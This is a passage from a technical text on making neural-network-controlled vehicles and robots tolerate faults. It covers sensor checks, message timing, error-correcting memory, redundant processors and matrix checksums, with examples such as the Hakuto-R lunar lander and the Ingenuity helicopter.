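| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

For about 20 control steps, or one second, after the wrist image froze, the robot moved almost exactly as it would have with a working camera. After 50 steps, the direction of its movements had almost no relation to the correct one. A check that detects the frozen image within the first second could therefore act before most of the harm occurs.

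Suh and colleagues also ran ten trials per fault on a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. When the camera overlooking the scene gave a black image, the robot succeeded nine times, though in two of those it touched something it should not have. When the image froze, it succeeded five times. The model also received the positions of the robot's joints, and a version without them never succeeded under either fault. When the fault was in the wrist camera, the robot failed every time.

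How much a robot depends on one camera varies with its other sensors. *StereoPolicy* (2026) reports that, for a robot with an external stereo camera, success in a tool-hanging task fell only from 96 to 94 per cent without the wrist camera. The success rate of a rival method that uses three-dimensional points fell from 76 to 62 per cent.

### Range, rate and frozen-value checks

The simplest check rejects values outside a possible range. For example, if a delivery drone never flies above 120 metres, the check rejects an altitude reading of 500 metres. It needs almost no computation but misses most plausible errors, including most of the spikes in the Qantas accident.

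A rate limit rejects changes that are faster than physically possible. If the drone can climb or descend at no more than 10 m/s and its altimeter reports ten times a second, its height can change by at most one metre between readings, so the limit is one metre plus some allowance for noise. A fall from 60 metres to 0 between two readings would mean a speed of 600 m/s, so the check would reject it.

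The software should compare each new value with the last one it accepted, and the permitted change has to grow with the time since then:

permitted change = maximum speed × time since the last accepted reading + noise allowance

After six seconds, the drone could have descended 60 metres, so the rate limit alone would accept a reading of 0. The limit gives other checks time to detect the fault, but it cannot reject a faulty sensor's readings for long. It also does not detect slow drift.

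A frozen-value check tests for exact repetition. Random noise changes the pixels slightly even when a camera and everything in front of it are still. If each of two million pixels independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its value from one image to the next, the chance that all of them did would be 0.9 to the power of two million, or about one in 10⁹¹⁵⁰⁰. Two identical images in a row therefore almost certainly indicate a fault, unless the image is completely black or overexposed. The software can compare a short checksum of each image instead of storing the whole image.

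The check must test for exact equality, because similar images are normal when the vehicle waits at a crossing. The same idea works on small regions of the image. A patch that stays nearly constant while the vehicle drives and the rest of the image changes is probably dirt, although this test can't distinguish dirt from part of the vehicle's own body.

An unchanging reading doesn't show whether a contact switch is working, because the switch should read "not touching" for an entire flight. To test the switch, the software has to compare its reading with an event that must change it, such as take-off.

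### Comparing a reading with other sensors and with a motion model

Software can compare the readings of two sensors that measure the same quantity. A wheel sensor and satellite navigation both give speed, and radar and lidar both give the distance to the car ahead. The allowed difference between readings has to cover differences in timing as well as ordinary noise, because a vehicle moving at 15 m/s covers 0.75 metres in 50 milliseconds. A larger difference shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault.

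A motion model supplies a comparison without a second sensor of the same kind. It predicts the next reading from the last position, the speed and the acceleration. Suppose a drone's model predicts a height of 60 metres with a standard deviation of 1.6 metres, and the altimeter's own error has a standard deviation of 1.2 metres. If the two errors are independent, the difference between reading and prediction has a standard deviation of

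√(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 metres

If the software predicts an altitude of 60 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, an altimeter reading of 0 is 60/2 = 30 standard deviations from the prediction. The software rejects the reading and continues with the prediction. This check might also have saved Amazon's MK30 drones.

The threshold has to balance missed faults against false alarms. If errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations rejects 0.27 per cent of good readings, or one every 12 seconds at 30 readings a second. A threshold of five standard deviations rejects one about every 16 hours. Real errors usually include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so engineers should set the threshold from recorded data.

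A small, steady error never reaches such a threshold, but averaging the differences between readings and predictions can expose it. If the noise in successive differences is independent, the average of 100 has a tenth of the standard deviation of one. A constant bias of one standard deviation, which can't be seen in a single reading, is then ten times the standard deviation of the average. This doesn't work if the faulty sensor's readings are used to update the model, because the predictions then drift along with the readings.

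### The Hakuto-R landing

During a Moon landing on 26 April 2023, a comparison of this kind caused the Japanese company ispace's lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, to reject a correct height reading. The lander calculated its height from an inertial sensor and also measured it with a laser rangefinder. According to SpaceNews, the two heights agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped away and the measured height rose by about three kilometres.

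ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) confirms that the software took this jump for a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s and estimated its height as zero while it was still about five kilometres up. At that speed, the remaining descent would have taken well over an hour. The fuel ran out first, and the lander fell to the surface.

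ispace had included the filter deliberately, to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed. After the critical design review in February 2021, it changed the landing site, which had been a plain with few craters. Its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. The filter relied on an assumption about the ground that had suited the old site much better.

The published accounts don't explain about two kilometres of the error, since the jump was about three kilometres and the final error was about five. Drift could explain the rest, because the rangefinder was no longer correcting the inertial estimate. The bias of 0.01 m/s² from the earlier example would add 1.8 kilometres in ten minutes, but ispace gives no figure for the drift.

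The basic weakness of comparing a sensor reading with a prediction is that a large difference doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Designs can address this in several ways.

While the software ignores the sensor that used to correct its prediction, it must increase the prediction's uncertainty. With the same bias of 0.01 m/s², the inertial height could be off by about 600 metres after six minutes. If the software treated that as one standard deviation, a difference of three kilometres would be only five standard deviations, and the software would accept the rangefinder again. If the uncertainty stayed at two metres, the software would never accept it.

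Six minutes may be too long in a landing, so the software should also check whether the rejected sensor's readings are consistent with each other. If the rangefinder's readings after the jump fall steadily at the speed the inertial sensor indicates, random errors are unlikely, but the readings could still have a constant offset of three kilometres. Consistent readings are therefore a reason to doubt the prediction as well as the sensor, and to look for other evidence.

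On a lander, that evidence could come from a terrain map showing the crater rim, or from contact sensors in the legs. If the height estimate puts the lander on the ground, but it is still descending and has touched nothing, the estimate must be wrong. The software should use the sensor again only after such a test. Airbus's rule on the Qantas aircraft accepted readings again after 1.2 seconds without making a new comparison, while the lander's software never accepted them again.

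ispace's next lander showed that suspicion of the rangefinder had been reasonable. It made a hard landing on 6 June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced the cause to the rangefinder's hardware, which delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #228* reports that correct readings began only about a kilometre above the surface, and that the rangefinder was a different model because the supplier had discontinued the old one. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) adds that, according to the company, the software corrections made after the first mission worked. No filter could have helped much at greater heights, because there was no valid rangefinder reading to accept.

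### Median voting

A third sensor can settle a disagreement between two others. If three altimeters read 60, 61 and 0 metres, their average is about 40 metres, but their median (the middle value) is 60. If only one of the three is wrong, the median always stays within the range of the two correct readings, however extreme the wrong value is.

The median of three readings fails if two sensors are wrong in the same direction. Suppose each sensor is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. If the faults are independent, two or more sensors are wrong at the same moment about three times in a million. But if one fault in a hundred has a shared cause, such as ice, that affects all three sensors, that cause alone makes them wrong together ten times in a million. Using different types of sensor in different places therefore helps more than adding a fourth identical one.

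Voting also needs three measurements of the same thing. A camera, a lidar and a radar do not produce comparable raw data, so voting can use only a derived quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Even then, the majority may be wrong, as when only the camera detects a pedestrian in dark clothing and the vote overrules it. Braking whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle avoids this, but every false alarm then stops the vehicle.

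### Training with missing sensors

Once a check has rejected a sensor, the network has to work without it. Developers can prepare the network for this by blanking sensors at random during training, which is called modality dropout. This table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for BEVFusion-MIT.

| Training and design | All sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
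| Random blanking only | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Random blanking alone improved the score without lidar but lowered the other two scores. Zhang and colleagues' design, Grace-BEV, adds a separate camera path that does not need lidar. They train this path first, then train the network to combine it with the lidar data, blanking one sensor in half of the examples during this second stage. Without lidar, Grace-BEV scores almost the same as the camera-only network, which scores 32.6, so it recovers about as much as the cameras alone can provide.

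Blanking works better in some networks than in others. In *MambaFusion* (2026), a network trained with a blanking probability of 15 per cent kept 67.3 per cent of its precision score without lidar and 85.2 per cent without cameras.

The choice of which sensor to blank during training also matters. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel. During training, their method estimates which input the model depends on most and blanks it in up to 60 per cent of the examples. An extra training term also discourages the model from depending on a single input. In the test, the robot had a 10 per cent chance of receiving no camera images each time it planned its next movements.

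The ordinary robot completed 14 of 30 trials with working cameras but only 2 with interruptions. The robot with targeted blanking completed 15 in both cases. A version with random blanking completed only 4 with working cameras, but it also lacked the extra training term, so the choice of which sensor to blank may not explain the whole difference. With working cameras, the robot with targeted blanking failed all five attempts to close a zipper, while the ordinary one succeeded in three. However, five trials per task are too few to compare individual tasks with confidence.

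A higher success rate doesn't guarantee safer movement. Suh and colleagues found that training with black images, or replacing a faulty camera's data inside the model, improved success in some conditions but increased unwanted contact in others.

A network can also learn to detect damage to part of an image. Tao and colleagues add artificial faults to camera and lidar data and record how badly each point is damaged, from 0 (intact) to 1 (destroyed). The network learns to estimate this damage and gives unreliable regions less weight before it merges the data from the two sensors. They report better driving in a simulator, but they say their list of faults is incomplete, so the method may not recognise damage unlike any fault on the list.

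Training with blank inputs prepares a network only for blank inputs. A frozen image is full of outdated detail, so the software should detect the repetition and replace the image with a blank one. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that this would usually reduce the harm even without such training. However, when the wrist camera failed after the robot had grasped an object, the robot dropped it more often with a black image than with a frozen one.

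### Messages that are late, lost, repeated or out of order

A reading can also be damaged, delayed or lost on its way from the sensor. *TAI-PRM* (Vyhmeister and Castane, 2024), a study of risks in industrial AI, lists data-link cables, lenses and sensors among the physical causes of failure. Software faults and overloaded networks can have the same effects as a bad cable.

| Message fault | Example | Remedy |
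|---|---|---|
| Late | A busy network holds an image back | A timestamp from the moment of capture, and an age limit |
| Lost | A connector opens briefly | A sequence counter, and a timer that notices silence |
| Repeated | A driver sends the same buffer twice | A sequence counter that has to advance |
| Inserted | A test tool sends old data on the same cable | A sender code and a checksum |
| Out of order | Two images take different routes | A sequence counter, with older messages discarded |

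A sequence counter gives each message the next number. If the vehicle receives images 41, 42 and 44, image 43 is missing. The camera has to set the counter, because driver software that numbers images on arrival would give a repeated old image a new number. An 8-bit counter starts again after 256 images, or about 8.5 seconds at 30 images a second. An interruption of exactly that length would leave no gap in the numbers, so the software also needs a timer.

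A timestamp has to record when the camera captured the image, because a stamp added on arrival hides any earlier delay. The camera and the computer also need synchronised clocks. If the clocks differ by 100 milliseconds and the vehicle is moving at 15 m/s, the computer's estimate of where the image was taken will be off by 1.5 metres.

The age limit follows from the error that the vehicle can tolerate:

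maximum age = tolerable position error ÷ speed

If an error of 1.5 metres is tolerable at 15 m/s, the software must reject any image older than 100 milliseconds. It can accept older data at lower speeds, but the calculation must also include the movement of other road users.

### Stale data and thermal slowdown

Messages can become old even if the cable and the sensor work properly. Suppose a camera delivers 30 images a second. When the processor is cool, it needs 25 milliseconds for each image and can keep up. A hot processor lowers its clock speed to prevent heat damage, and if this doubles the time to 50 milliseconds, it can process only 20 of the 30 images each second.

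The software places the waiting images in a queue, which grows by ten images a second. After ten seconds, 300 images have arrived and the processor has finished 200. The next one in line arrived about 6.7 seconds after the start, so it is 3.3 seconds old. At 15 m/s, the vehicle has travelled 50 metres since the camera took it. In general:

age = elapsed time × (1 − processing rate ÷ arrival rate)

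Images can arrive intact and in the right order but more than two seconds late. The network may then correctly find no pedestrian in them, even though one stepped into the road two seconds ago. A range check, a frozen-value check and a sequence counter would all pass this data, and only the age of the images shows the fault.

The remedy is a bounded queue, which holds a fixed number of images and discards the oldest when it is full. If the queue holds only one image, the processor always takes the newest. That image is at most 33 milliseconds old when processing starts and 83 milliseconds old when the result is ready. The vehicle travels about 1.25 metres in those 83 milliseconds. The system discards a third of its images, but the delay no longer grows.

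If the queue discarded new images rather than old ones, a full queue of ten would delay every image by about half a second for as long as the processor stayed hot. The controller still needs an age limit, because other programs or a further drop in clock speed can delay the result after the image has left the queue.

### The Mars helicopter's sixth flight

On 22 May 2021, the loss of a single image nearly upset NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. The helicopter tracked its movement with an inertial sensor and used images from a downward-facing camera to correct the accumulated error 30 times a second. For each image, the software read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and ripples in the sand should appear at that time, and used the difference from their actual positions to correct its estimate of the helicopter's movement. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars helicopter lands safely after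 serious inflight anomaly*, this works well only if the software has the exact time between images.

According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, one image was lost about 54 seconds into the flight, and every later image had an inaccurate timestamp. As a result, the software kept correcting errors that did not exist, which made the helicopter swing back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees.

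NASA doesn't explain how the timestamps shifted. The same effect could occur if images and timestamps went through separate queues and were paired by position. If an image was lost but its timestamp remained, every later image would get the timestamp of the one before it. The helicopter was flying at 4 m/s, so a shift of one image would equal about 13 centimetres of travel. Each error would be small and the timestamps would still be evenly spaced, so checking either stream alone might not detect the problem. Giving each image and its timestamp the same sequence number would make the mismatch detectable immediately.

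The helicopter landed within about five metres of its target. NASA credits the control system's large stability margin, designed to tolerate errors, including timing errors. The software also stopped using camera images during the last part of the descent, as planned, and the swinging stopped. Engineers can measure such a margin before deployment by shifting the timestamps a few milliseconds further in each simulator run until the vehicle starts to swing.

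## Protecting memory and computation

Checks on sensor data can't catch errors that occur after the data arrive, such as a flipped bit in the weights or a wrong sum in the processor. To detect these errors, the system needs something to compare the value with, which takes extra resources. Clause 9.8 of ISO/IEC TR 24028, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, groups the methods by the type of resource engineers add.

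| What engineers add | Examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Two processors that check each other, or three that vote | Chip area and power |
| Information | Check bits in memory, checksums on matrices | Storage and some computing time |
| Time | Repeating a calculation | Delay and energy |

Neural networks can also be protected with very little duplication, for example by limiting the values in each layer or training the network to work with damaged weights.

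### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each word of data. Each check bit makes the number of ones in a certain group of positions even. The groups are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it, so position 5 belongs to groups 4 and 1. If bit 5 flips, only the checks on groups 4 and 1 fail. Those numbers add up to 5, so the memory controller flips bit 5 back.

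A word of 64 data bits needs seven such check bits. Seven checks have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of passes and failures, enough to give a different pattern to each of the 71 bit positions and to "no error". Six checks have only 64. An eighth check bit, which covers the whole word, distinguishes two flips from one. The code then corrects any single flip in a word and detects any two, with a storage overhead of 8/64, or 12.5 per cent. The example network's 25 megabytes of weights fill 3.125 million words, so their check bits take up another 3.1 megabytes.

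Three bit flips in one word can look like a single flip of a different bit. The controller then "corrects" that bit, which was right, and leaves the word with four wrong bits instead of three.

Single flips can also accumulate. If one bit of a word flips today and another next week, the code can no longer correct the word. Scrubbing reduces this risk: the controller regularly reads every word and writes the corrected version back. If n random flips fall on N words between two scrubs, the expected number of words with two flips is roughly

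n²/(2N)

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) uses a rate of about one bit flip per million bits per day in low Earth orbit. The example network has 225 million bits, including check bits, so it would have about 225 flips a day.

| Time between scrubs | Expected words with two flips in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.3 |
| One day | 0.24 |
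| One hour | 0.01 |

Scrubbing makes almost no difference for the delivery vehicle, because at roughly one bit flip in 10,000 hours, two independent flips in the same word are extremely unlikely.

On the ground, a single particle that flips several neighbouring bits at once is a more serious problem, because scrubbing cannot correct one flip before the next occurs. Designers therefore interleave memory words so that neighbouring cells belong to different words and each word gets only one flip. This fails when the flips spread across more cells than the interleaving separates. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Hardware-AI at the Cloud*, warn that multi-bit flips that today's codes cannot handle are a main weakness of newer chips.

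Ma and Bloom measured the effect of such bursts in simulation. They used six small networks, each with 18,000 to 70,000 8-bit weights, that predict numbers such as house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine. A third of the simulated strikes flipped more than one bit. The score for a protection method was its extra prediction error divided by that of an unprotected network, so a score of 1 means no benefit. When at most 1 per cent of the bits were wrong, error-correcting memory had a median score of 0.49. Over the whole range, up to complete corruption, its score was 0.99.

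Those fault levels are extreme, since a 1 per cent fault rate would mean two million wrong bits in the example network. Ma and Bloom calculate that memory in an airliner would accumulate only four wrong bits in ten million over 10,000 hours. They conclude that their more elaborate defence is unnecessary there, because even an unprotected network would show no measurable loss.

That is true of the average error, but safety also depends on rare bad outcomes. An error rate of four bits in ten million would leave 80 wrong bits in the example network. If each had the 1 per cent chance of doing harm assumed in the earlier fault test, the chance of at least one harmful flip would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 per cent. Error-correcting memory is good at removing such rare, scattered flips.

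Error-correcting memory can't correct a wrong calculation, because the check bits show only whether a word has changed since the controller stored it. If a multiplier returns a wrong result, the memory stores the wrong number with valid check bits. Angione and colleagues simulated 67,969 faults in which a signal in a floating-point unit switches too slowly. Manufacturing tests and additional functional tests together missed 2,658 of them, or about 4 per cent. A chip with one of those defects could pass its tests, and error-correcting memory would not detect the defect.

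Weights stay constant while the vehicle operates, so they also allow a check that needs fewer resources. The software can calculate a checksum for each block of weights, compare it with the value from the factory, and reload a damaged block from flash. Checking all 25 megabytes once a second limits the damage from a bit flip to about 30 images, rather than a whole shift's images. The method needs an intact copy in flash, and it can't protect intermediate values, which change with every image.

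### Two processors in lockstep

Two processors in lockstep execute the same instructions on the same inputs, and a comparator circuit checks that their outputs match at every step. Designers often run one processor a few clock ticks behind the other, so that a brief voltage dip affects them at different points in the program. A mismatch reveals an error before the wrong value leaves the chip but does not show which processor made the error, so the system has to repeat the work, restart or switch to a fallback.

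Lockstep roughly doubles the area and power of the part it protects. This is practical for a small control processor but hard to justify for an accelerator that already uses most of the vehicle's computing power. Lockstep also requires both processors to produce identical bits, which accelerators may not do if the order in which they add numbers varies, because the order affects rounding.

Lockstep does not detect a flipped bit in a weight if both processors read that weight from the same memory, because both then calculate the same wrong score. It therefore needs to be used with error-correcting memory. It also can't detect a software mistake or a wrong input, such as the false spikes on the Qantas flight.

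### Triple voting and common causes

With three processors, the system can continue after an error. If they return 50, 50 and 114, a voter outputs the majority value, 50. Clause 9.8 also includes switching to a spare when the active unit fails. The spare can stay off until then to save power, but switching takes time, and the system first needs a check to detect the failure.

Triple voting needs at least three times the hardware, and the voter can also fail. Ma and Bloom note that triplicating dense memory is particularly expensive, so designers often triplicate the computing circuits and protect the memory with error-correcting codes. ECON-T, a neural-network chip for particle physics, is an exception. It also triplicates its stored weights and automatically corrects a copy that differs from the other two.

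Suppose each copy fails with probability p = 0.001 during a mission. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two of the three copies fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or three in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of failures have a common cause, such as a dip in a shared power supply, that disables every copy. Common causes alone then defeat the vote with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million.

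| Number of copies | Failures per million missions, all independent | Failures per million missions, 5% common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 50 |

Triple voting makes failure about 19 times less likely when common causes are included, compared with 333 times when they are ignored. Adding two more copies hardly helps. Engineers would have to reduce the common-cause share to 0.3 per cent for common causes to contribute as little as independent failures.

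The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the real share is hard to measure because double failures are rare. The share depends on how much the copies have in common. Separate power supplies, clocks and cooling remove some shared causes of failure, and physical distance helps protect against local heat or water.

### Different chips and different models

Three identical chips share any design flaw. To guard against common causes, clause 9.8 recommends diversity, which means using copies that differ in design. Two processors from different makers are unlikely to have the same slow circuit or to miscalculate at the same temperature. If diversity reduced the common-cause share from 5 to 1 per cent, common causes would defeat the vote 10 times in a million rather than 50. Common-cause failures would still outnumber independent ones, because different chips can sit in the same flooded housing.

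Different chips may also round differently, so the comparator has to allow a small difference between their results. An error smaller than that allowance goes undetected.

The vehicle could run two networks with different structures, which would also protect it against some mistakes unrelated to hardware. But two such networks often disagree even when neither is faulty. If they gave different answers for 1 per cent of images, a comparison at 30 images a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds. The comparison therefore has to use something steadier, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle over several images, which makes it slower to detect a fault.

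Two models trained on the same images can also make the same mistakes. If few of those images showed people in wheelchairs at night, both models may miss such a person. A radar check that brakes for any close object doesn't depend on those images, so it is less likely to fail in the same situations.

### Repeating the calculation

With repetition, the software runs the network twice on the same image and compares the results. This exposes most transient errors in the calculation and needs no second processor. Clause 9.8 mentions repeating the calculation at random times, presumably so that a regular disturbance does not affect both runs in the same way.

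The delivery vehicle doesn't have time to process every image twice. Each run takes 25 milliseconds and a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the vehicle would have to discard a third of its images. The spare 8 milliseconds per image are enough to process one image in three twice, but the vehicle would not detect a transient error in either of the other two.

Software that repeats a calculation to catch temporary faults can also expose a permanent defect if it does the second run on another core or with different numbers. To check 6 × 8, for example, it can calculate 12 × 8 and halve the result. The bits of 12 are one place further left than those of 6, so a wire stuck at 0 would affect a different bit. Repetition fails if a bit of a weight has flipped in memory, because both runs use the wrong weight.

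### Checksums on matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and software can check a product without recalculating it. The method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, goes back to a 1984 paper by Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham.

Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To find what the columns of C must add up to, add up the columns of A, which gives (4, 6), and multiply this by B:

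4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

For the rows of C, add up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by these sums:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Now suppose a bit worth 64 flips in the last entry of C and turns 50 into 114.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 114 | 157 | 93 | 64 |
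| Actual sum | 62 | 136 | | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | | |
| Difference | 0 | 64 | | | |

The wrong entry is where row 2 and column 2 cross, and the difference gives the correction: 114 − 64 = 50.

*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that locates the error from row sums alone. It adds a second sum, which multiplies each entry by its column number. For row 2, this sum should be 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but the corrupted row gives 1 × 43 + 2 × 114 = 271. The difference is 128. Dividing it by 64, the error in the plain row sum, gives 2, so the error is in column 2.

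Correction becomes unreliable when there are several errors. For example, if two entries on one diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix are both too high by 64, every row and column sum is too high by 64, which would also happen if the errors were on the other diagonal. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) proposes a code for some error patterns that existing checksums cannot correct. A vehicle rarely needs this, because it can repeat a multiplication that fails the check. Errors escape detection only if they cancel out in every sum that the software checks.

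Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while a checksum along one side takes a few million operations at most. The measured overhead is higher than these counts suggest because the chip also has to move data and make comparisons. Gao and colleagues measured an average checksum overhead of 11.98 per cent on Huawei's Ascend 910B, a data-centre AI chip, and put the overhead of duplicating the calculation at over 200 per cent. A second run should in principle add only about 100 per cent, but checksums add much less than either figure.

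The checksum can protect both the weights and the arithmetic if the software calculates it once, when it loads the weights from flash. If a weight flips after that, the product disagrees with the stored sum unless the input to that weight is zero. If the software instead adds up the weights just before each multiplication, a flipped weight enters both the product and the checksum, and the two still agree.

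A checksum can also detect when a calculation never ran, because the zeros or old results left in the output memory will not normally add up to the expected sum. The check covers only matrix products, so activation functions, normalisation and the code that schedules the work need other protection.

### Rounding and the tolerance

With integers, the two sums are exactly equal unless there is a fault. The delivery vehicle's software can therefore treat any difference as a fault, provided it checks the 32-bit sums before the chip converts them to eight bits.

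Floating-point numbers make checksums harder to use, because the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, the numbers just above 256 go up in steps of 2. The format can't represent 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. The checksum adds the same numbers in a different order from the product, so the two can differ even on a chip with no faults. The software therefore has to tolerate small differences, and it misses any fault whose effect is smaller than the tolerance.

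The classical rule multiplies the number of products in each sum by the format's rounding unit, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the result is about 0.0005 with 32-bit floats but 32 with bfloat16, so the rule gives no usable tolerance for bfloat16.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured a tolerance instead. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one graphics processor. He used the largest checksum differences to extrapolate a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped single bits in the results.

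| Flipped part of the bfloat16 number | Detected |
|---|---|
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Four highest exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| Four lowest exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
| Four highest fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| Three lowest fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

Before collecting data, Khosla set a target of detecting 90 per cent of exponent flips, and the method detected 76 per cent. Some misses can be explained by exponent bits flipping from 1 to 0. Such a flip can shrink a value almost to zero, but the error is no larger than the original value, which may be below the tolerance. Flips in the low fraction bits went undetected even when he flipped four at once.

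Khosla's analysis also missed some of the largest errors at first because of a programming mistake. A bit flip can make the difference between the sums infinite or NaN, and the analysis counted such cases as undetected, which lowered the apparent detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests. Software that uses a tolerance should therefore treat any infinite or NaN result as an alarm.

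Gao and colleagues calculate the tolerance from the mean, maximum and minimum of each row. They detected every flip in the four highest exponent bits and over 99 per cent in the next one, but only 0 to 20 per cent in the lowest exponent bit. The higher rates may come from differences in data, matrix size or injection method. Both studies flipped bits in software, so neither measures how often checksums catch real chip defects.

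The studies' results also differ on whether longer sums hide errors. Khosla found no such effect for sums of 512 to 8,192 products. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, lengthening the sums from 1,024 to 4,096 products reduced detection of errors in one exponent bit from 73 to 40 per cent. This may be because Khosla measured a new tolerance for each length, whereas Gao and colleagues used a formula that sets a looser tolerance as matrices grow, from 48 times the actual rounding difference for small matrices to 158 times for large ones.

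Many accelerators add up 16-bit products in 32-bit registers and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking the sum inside the chip, before this rounding, is about 1,000 times more sensitive than checking it afterward. Checking there requires changes to the multiplication code, which a vehicle maker may not be able to make.

False alarms limit how far engineers can lower the tolerance. A floating-point network that uses 50 matrix products per image and processes 30 images a second performs 1,500 products a second. At Khosla's target of one false alarm per million products, it would raise one about every 11 minutes. Gao and colleagues saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting, but that rules out only rates above roughly 3 in 100,000, and a network at that rate would raise a false alarm about every 22 seconds. Repeating the product after an alarm may not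 help, because a chip that always adds in the same order will round the same way again. The software could instead repeat it in a more precise format.

A single missed flip in a low fraction bit rarely changes an answer, but real defects can cause many small errors. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues, who tried checksums on 15 data-centre machines known to corrupt results silently. The checksums failed to flag 14 of them, even with 32-bit floats. Ma and colleagues attributed this to errors small enough to pass as rounding. Khosla concludes that checksums are a low-overhead first filter but don't catch every error. The result does not apply directly to the delivery vehicle, since its integer checksums need no tolerance for rounding.

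An alternative check uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large each entry of a product can be. The entry in row 2 and column 2 of the example combines the row (3, 4), of length √(9 + 16) = 5, with the column (6, 8), of length √(36 + 64) = 10, so it cannot exceed 5 × 10 = 50. The corrupted value, 114, exceeds this limit. If the flip had turned 50 into 18, this check would have missed the error, but the checksum would have caught it. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) compares this approach with V-ABFT and describes a version that saves storage by using one limit for the whole matrix. That limit must allow for the largest possible entry, so it is looser for all the others.

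### Limits on activation values

Software can also compare a layer's values with their normal range. Suppose the values in one layer stay between 0 and 6 on thousands of undamaged test images. If a flipped exponent bit produces 10³⁸, the software replaces it with 6 or 0. This takes one comparison per value and almost no storage. The software must test for NaN separately, because checking whether NaN is above or below a limit always returns false.

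The method is useful for floating-point networks, where a single value far outside the normal range can ruin the output. It helps much less in 8-bit networks. In Ma and Bloom's tests, two versions scored 0.98 and 0.99 on average, where 1 means no benefit, because a flipped 8-bit weight rarely pushes a value outside the normal range. In the delivery vehicle, the conversion from 32-bit sums to 8 bits already clips the largest errors.

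Limits can also damage correct results. An unusual but real scene may produce a value of 7 in a layer that never exceeded 6 in testing. Clipping that value may not matter in a classifier, but a network that estimates a distance uses the size of its internal values, so clipping them can change the estimate.

### Training a network for faults

In fault-aware training, developers deliberately damage the network while it learns. Ma and Bloom set a quarter of the weights in a block to zero, or reverse the sign of 15 per cent of them, and penalise the network if its prediction changes. The network then learns to rely less on any single weight. The extra work happens before deployment, so the training by itself adds no computing time in the vehicle.

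The benefit was modest. Ma and Bloom tested their own versions of two earlier methods that combine such training with limits on activation values. Both scored about 0.9 over the whole range of fault levels.

The paper's own method adds a repair step. The network is trained so that the weights in each row largely follow a smooth pattern made of up to 32 cosine waves. A badly corrupted weight then stands out, and the software replaces it with a value calculated from its neighbours. The same step repairs values passed between layers. Over the whole range of error rates, the method's median score was 0.72, compared with 0.99 for error-correcting memory (lower is better). But when at most 1 per cent of bits were wrong, error-correcting memory did better, with 0.49 against 0.76.

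The repair step multiplies the amount of arithmetic by 2 to 2.5 in the standard example, even if the software repairs the stored weights only once every 256 runs. It also increased the error of an undamaged network by about 2 per cent on average and by 12 per cent in the worst case. Developers can't add it to a finished network, because it depends on how the network was trained. It therefore suits a satellite without error-correcting memory much better than a delivery vehicle.

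### Protecting only the sensitive parts

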